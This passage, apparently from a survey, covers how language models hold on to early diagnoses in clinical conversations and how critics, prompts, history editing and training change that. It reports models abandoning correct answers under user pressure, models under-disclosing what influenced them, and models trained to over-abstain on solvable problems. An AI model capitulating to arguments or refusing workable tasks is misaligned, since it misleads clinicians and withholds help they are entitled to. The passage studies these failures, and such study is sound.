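Unlike a judge, a critic looks for faults in a diagnosis and leaves the decision to others. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations Using Large Language Models*. Several copies of GPT-4 discussed 16 cases in which a cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis, and one copy played devil's advocate. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, the best arrangement had the correct diagnosis among its top two in 76 percent of runs. Because no run began with a correct diagnosis, the experiment could not show whether the critic would also talk the others out of correct ones.

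Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, is more elaborate. It has five roles, all using the same underlying model:

- One role keeps a ranked list of diagnoses.
- One chooses the tests.
- The challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out findings that contradict the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
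- One watches the cost.
- The checklist keeper makes sure that the requested tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent, which is a narrower job than a doctor's diagnostic checklist.

In 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the orchestrator had to request each finding. The table compares it with o3, the model it ran on.

| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
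|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted panel cut the cost by about 70 percent but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. The versions in the study differ in what they can order, how much they can spend and whether several panels work together. No version removes only the challenger, so we can't tell from the results whether the challenger reduced anchoring.

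A critic's value also depends on how the first model responds to criticism. Lopez and colleagues measured this by having a clinician argue with the model after it chose a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it gave up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 points |
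| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 points |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 points |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B changed their answers in response to nearly every argument, so a critic that objected to everything would make them abandon nearly all their correct answers. Reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3-80B far less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The cases may partly explain this, because the errors that remain after long reasoning are probably harder to correct.

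A critic's effectiveness also depends on what it can read. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* found that models disclosed the influence of a bare assertion less than that of fabricated evidence. Detecting that influence depended on text that most deployed systems don't expose. A critic that sees only the final reply may find a coherent argument for heart failure and no sign that the diagnosis came from the user.

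### Writing and testing a timeout

The simplest timeout is "Are you sure?", which helped Gemini 3 Pro slightly but halved GPT-5.2's correct answers in the experiment described earlier. Asking a model to reflect at greater length has risks as well. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) warns that repeated reflection could amplify confident but wrong reasoning. A better prompt would give the model a specific task, as guided reflection does for doctors:

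> Before you give a final diagnosis, review the case.
>
> 1. List every finding so far. Leave out any diagnosis that you or the user suggested.
> 2. Name the current diagnosis and two others that could explain the main symptom, including the most dangerous one.
> 3. For each finding, say which of the three it supports and how strongly. If it supports them equally, say so.
> 4. If you discount a finding, cite the fact in this case that justifies it.
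> 5. Choose the diagnosis that best fits the patient's history and all the findings. Give some weight to the user's opinion but none to your earlier replies. Keep the current diagnosis if it still fits best.

Step 4 is meant to stop a model from attributing a normal BNP to obesity when nobody has mentioned the patient's weight. The last sentence is intended to prevent change for its own sake. The developer's code should send the prompt at a fixed point, such as before any treatment plan.

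An evaluator could test it in the arm of the four-arm design where the model answers early, using 200 misleading cases and their 200 twins, in which the framing is right. The test needs a third condition in which the evaluator only asks the model to answer again, because a second attempt can help by itself. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right answers when the framing is wrong | Right answers when the framing is right |
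|---|---|---|
| No timeout | 140 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Simple request to answer again | 146 of 200 | 188 of 200 |
| Timeout | 164 of 200 | 186 of 200 |

These results would show that the timeout works, because it gets 18 more misleading cases right than a simple second attempt does, and only two fewer twins. Compared with no timeout, accuracy is 12 points higher on the misleading cases and 2 points lower on the twins. The timeout would therefore raise overall accuracy if more than 2 / (12 + 2), or one in seven, conversations began with a wrong framing.

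A more aggressive prompt might get 180 of the misleading cases right but only 160 of the twins. The gain of 20 points and loss of 15 would raise the break-even share to 43 percent. Most doctors' first impressions are probably wrong less often than that, so this prompt would do more harm than good.

Evaluators need a precise estimate of the loss on the twins, because it applies to every conversation in which the framing was right. If the timeout made the model abandon six correct answers and fix two wrong ones, the net loss would be 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a gain of 0.8 to a loss of 4.8. With a loss of 4.8 points, the break-even share would be 29 percent instead of 14. Evaluators should therefore run more twins than misleading cases, and report how many correct answers the model abandoned as well as the net loss.

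Accuracy also weights all errors equally. A clinic might accept a timeout that slightly lowers overall accuracy if it leads to more unnecessary scans but fewer missed clots.

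## Changing what the model sees and how it is trained

A language model processes the whole transcript again at every turn, so software can delete an earlier answer, such as a first diagnosis, before the model writes its next reply. Developers can also retrain a model to rely less on what it has already written. In tests on maths, programming and tool use, both approaches recover much of the accuracy that models lose in conversation, but none of these tests involves a diagnosis that later findings contradict.

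### Repeating what the user said

The mildest change is to add text without removing any. Laban and colleagues tried two versions on their four right-or-wrong tasks. The first is the final recap described earlier, which comes in an extra message at the end. The second, a running recap, repeats everything the user has said so far at every turn, so the fifth message of the snowball problem would contain all five facts.

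| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One shard per turn, with running recaps | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One shard per turn, then a final recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

For GPT-4o, the final recap closes about half of the gap to the original instruction, and running recaps close 18 percent of it. For GPT-4o-mini, the final recap closes 44 percent and running recaps close 31 percent. Laban and colleagues put the benefit of running recaps at 15 to 20 percent, which matches only the GPT-4o result. They consider the final recap unrealistic because an assistant can't know which message will be the last. A developer could still trigger one before an important step, such as a treatment plan.

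With running recaps, the last message contains the same facts as the single-message list, yet GPT-4o scores 25.6 points lower, so forgetting can't explain the gap. The difference is that incomplete versions of the question and the model's answers to them come before the last message. The final recap probably does better than running recaps because it gives the model an extra attempt and tells it that its earlier solutions were wrong.

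### Deleting the model's earlier replies

If the model's earlier replies cause the problem, removing them should help more than repeating the facts. To test this, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, took conversations with an unmodified Qwen2.5 model, kept the user's messages, deleted all the model's earlier replies and had it write the last reply again.

| Task | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies deleted |
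|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| School maths | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

This is better evidence for contextual inertia than asking a judge to trace errors back through a transcript, because only the earlier replies changed. The Python gain is nine problems out of 164 and may be due to chance. Part of the large gain on tool calls may come from the scoring, which penalises a model for not repeating requests it has already made.

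Real conversations often depend on what the model said before. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, regenerated replies in real chats with shorter histories, and GPT-5 judged the results. Deleting the model's earlier replies made new ones modestly worse, while replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat the full history. With the full history, another model found errors carried over from earlier replies in 14 percent of GPT-5.2's replies. In one example, a user switches to a different method of analysing data, and the model copies over a setting from the first method.

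To check whether the length of the history caused the errors, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. Every carried-over error they retested disappeared. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it seems, because without the earlier replies the judge could not identify any error as carried over.

Deleting the model's side of the transcript fails when it holds information that exists nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested agents that handle calls about faulty phones and run diagnostic checks. Deleting the agent's side also deleted the results of those checks, so the agents repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. All three models in the main comparison scored zero, against 68 to 79 percent with the full history. A medical agent that orders its own tests would have the same problem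 unless the software kept the results and deleted only the agent's comments on them.

Deleting the model's replies also leaves the user's framing in place. In the heart failure example, the label is in the doctor's own message, so deletion could remove the commitment effect but not the effect of the label.

A claim that is retracted but left in the conversation can still influence a model. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a scripted user argue for a wrong answer over several turns, then compared ways of undoing the effect in seven open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The study measured how much more probability a model gave the wrong answer than it did in a conversation where nobody had suggested it. On one set of exam questions, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more probability after being told to ignore the user's earlier claims.

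A full retraction by the user, a stronger system instruction and a request to verify the answer each restored normal behaviour in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and dataset. A neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the history restored it in all 14. Deletion was almost certain to work, because it leaves the model with nearly the same input as in the clean conversation. The failure of the retractions is more informative, and *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a similar lingering effect after users explicitly correct a model's interpretation. It notes that a model can list hypotheses or revise part of its answer while still relying on the old interpretation.

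Strong evidence did overcome the pressure in Shnaidman's experiment. Accuracy rose from 37 to 93 percent when the model received trusted evidence with the full history still in place. But that evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and a normal BNP result is much less decisive.

### Starting afresh from a summary

According to The Decoder, Laban's team advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarise all their requests, then start a new chat from that summary. This is risky because the model also reads its own earlier answers when it writes the summary.

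*Agentic Context Management* avoids this by splitting the work. One model call receives only the user's messages and lists the user's requirements. A second call compares the earlier replies with that list and notes what was right and wrong. The software then replaces the conversation with the list, the earlier work that passed the check, and the user's latest message. The table shows the results for gpt-5.4-mini on 107 database tasks.

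| What the model reads | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% |
| User's information joined in one message | 63.6% |
| User's messages only | 69.2% |
| Conversation rebuilt from the user's requirements | 75.7% |

The faithful summary didn't help at all. Its instructions were to preserve content rather than look for mistakes, and none of the 340 summaries flagged an error by the model. A faithful summary of the heart failure conversation would record that the patient has a flare and needs diuretics, because both sides said so.

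Letting the first call see the model's replies was worse still. In a version that added the analysis to the conversation instead of replacing the conversation with it, GPT-5-mini solved 80 percent of the maths problems when that call received only the user's messages, 40 percent when it received everything, and 60 percent with no intervention. Telling the call to rely only on what the user had said didn't eliminate the difference. These were single runs on about 20 problems chosen for their difficulty, so the exact figures are uncertain. A user could avoid the problem by copying only their own messages into the new chat. A doctor who did this could also leave out "heart failure flare" and paste only the findings.

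The rebuilt conversation did worse in tool use, scoring 58 to 72 percent on the phone-fault calls, below the full history for every model. The check on earlier replies is also less selective than described. In a separate test, the rebuilt version kept only five of 66 passages from the model's replies, so nearly all the benefit must come from restating the user's side. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) pursues a more precise alternative, finding the faulty turn and repairing it, which would suit conversations where most of the earlier work is sound.

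A summary's content matters more than its length. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) compared memories of the same size. When the memory kept a wrong conclusion but dropped the evidence behind it, the model confidently repeated the old value even after a later correction. The same correction succeeded when the memory kept the evidence. For example, "Heart failure flare, on diuretics" is about as long as "swollen calf, normal BNP, clear X-ray", but only the second contains the findings the model would need to reconsider the diagnosis.

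Resetting a conversation also requires deciding when to do it. *ERGO* (2025) resets when the model's word probabilities become more spread out, a sign of uncertainty, by merging the user's messages into a new prompt. It reports a 56.6 percent improvement over ordinary conversations. But a model that is confidently wrong, as the triage models often were, won't trigger a reset.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for other warning signs, but measures of coherence and stability stayed flat or rose while accuracy fell. The paper attributes much of this to how little can be learned from a single 100-turn conversation. A reset at a fixed point doesn't require a warning sign.

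### Training with single-turn anchors

Editing the transcript doesn't change the model's tendency to hold to its first interpretation. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term contextual inertia, try to change that tendency with a method called reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors. Confusingly, "anchor" here means a reference answer, like the one the model gives when it gets the whole problem in one message. The training pulls the model's answers in conversation towards that reference.

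1. GPT-4o turns school maths problems into the two kinds of conversation described earlier, in which the user either adds missing facts or corrects wrong values.
2. A filter keeps only the conversations that make the model do worse. The model's average accuracy with the full, correct problem in one message has to be higher than its average accuracy at the end of the conversation.
3. For each remaining conversation, the model writes a group of G alternative final replies.
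4. Each reply earns a reward based on whether it is correct and how closely it resembles a single-message answer.
5. Training makes replies with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward is:

R = Rᵥ + Rₛ / G

Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Rᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The anchor term, Rₛ, is calculated from p₁ to p_T, the probabilities that the original model, after reading the whole problem in one message, would give to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an Rₛ of 0.71. Taking the T-th root stops long replies from scoring lower just because they are long.

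A reply to the snowball problem that only adjusts the old answer of three hours would get a low Rₛ, because a model given all five facts at once would be unlikely to produce it.

Dividing the anchor term by the group size, G, ensures that a correct reply earns more than a wrong one. In a group of four, a correct reply earns between 1 and 1.25 and a wrong one at most 0.25. The anchor term matters most when all four replies are wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the anchor term, the reply closest to single-message reasoning still earns the most.

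The table shows accuracy on maths conversations before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) and after training with anchors.

| Model | Added facts: before | Ordinary RL | Anchors | Corrections: before | Ordinary RL | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 60.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
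| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

When the user adds facts, models trained with anchors score 4 to 8 points higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the user corrects earlier values, which is closer to the heart failure case, the average advantage is less than one point, and Qwen2.5-7B does slightly worse with anchors. Most of the improvement on corrections seems to come from practice with right-or-wrong feedback.

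Training with the anchors also raised all four models' accuracy on Python conversations, although they had trained only on maths. After training, final replies still resembled the previous reply when the history was good, but less so when it was bad. The method worked about as well with the anchor term alone, which could be useful in medicine, where software usually can't check a diagnosis.

An independent retest found smaller gains. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps with each method and averaged the results across four kinds of task. Accuracy in conversation rose from 52.8 percent to 55.2 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning, 57.6 percent with single-turn anchors and 66.1 percent with their own method. Their method also trains the model's mid-conversation replies, pulling each one towards what the model would have written after reading only the user's messages.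 They were comparing a rival's method with their own, and so short a training run may favour some methods over others.

### Training models to wait or ask

Developers can also train a model not to answer prematurely. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) withheld necessary facts in about a tenth of the training conversations and rewarded the model for replying "Abstain". In the rest, they rewarded a correct final answer. They began with two-message conversations and increased the length to five messages as the model improved.

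Before training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in conversation was 62.6 percent of its accuracy with the same shards in one message. Training raised this ratio to 75.1 percent. The model also recognised unsolvable questions 73.4 percent of the time, up from 33.5 percent.

Too much of this training makes a model worse at solving problems. When half of the practice conversations were unsolvable, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B abstained correctly 92.8 percent of the time, but its accuracy in conversation fell from 58.8 percent of its single-message accuracy before training to 27.4 percent after. Abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so the model abstained on solvable problems too.

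Waiting for missing details is also only part of the solution. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models in two stages, first to wait or ask for missing details, then to match their own single-message answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B solved 71.5 percent of maths problems in one message but 44.7 percent in conversation. The first stage raised the conversation score to 55.6 percent, recovering only about two fifths of the loss, and both stages together raised it to 71.7 percent.

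*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask questions. Wu and colleagues estimate a reply's value by simulating the next few turns with another model as the user, then scoring the result for task success, length and engagement. A question that leads to a better document three turns later can therefore score higher than an immediate draft. In a study with 201 people, users of the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time.

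CollabLLM did not improve accuracy when Chen and colleagues tested it on problems split across turns. On maths, it scored 43.3 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 65.4 percent for the version trained with anchors. Good questions do little to raise the score in this test, because the simulated user reveals at most one fact per turn and eventually reveals them all. Training with anchors gave better results than training to abstain on maths and tool calls but worse results on programming and databases, and the averages were similar.

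Waiting or asking can't help when the user corrects an answer the model has already given. When the user changes Jay's rate from 28 snowballs an hour to 20, the first message was complete, and the only possible mistake is to keep the old answer. Nor can waiting or asking help a doctor who needs a working diagnosis for a breathless patient before all the results are back. A model that refused to give a diagnosis would be less useful and no better at revising it.

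### From maths problems to patients

The models in these training studies have at most 14 billion parameters and learned mostly from maths and programming tasks. Larger models may respond differently. The corrections are also much more explicit than clinical evidence. A user who says "it's 20, not 28" identifies the error and supplies the right value, while a normal BNP only makes heart failure less likely. *Found in Conversation* includes a small test in which the user states false values and later corrects them. The trained model performed well, but this was also a maths test with explicit corrections.

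A more serious worry is that every correction in the anchor training is right, so the training doesn't penalize a model for accepting whatever the user said last. Such a model could become easier to talk out of a correct diagnosis. The filter might have a similar effect, because it keeps only conversations whose history lowers accuracy. The replies that stayed close to good histories are reassuring about the filter, but Chen and colleagues didn't test false corrections. A proper test would include them, along with matched cases in which the first diagnosis is right.

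The reference answer may also be anchored. If the single message used for training includes the doctor's remark about a heart failure flare, the model will learn to match an answer that already gives the remark too much weight. In the maths problems, the researchers know which values are wrong and can leave them out of the reference. For a clinical version, someone would have to decide whether the doctor's opinion belongs in the reference, and a filter based on correctness would need cases with confirmed diagnoses.
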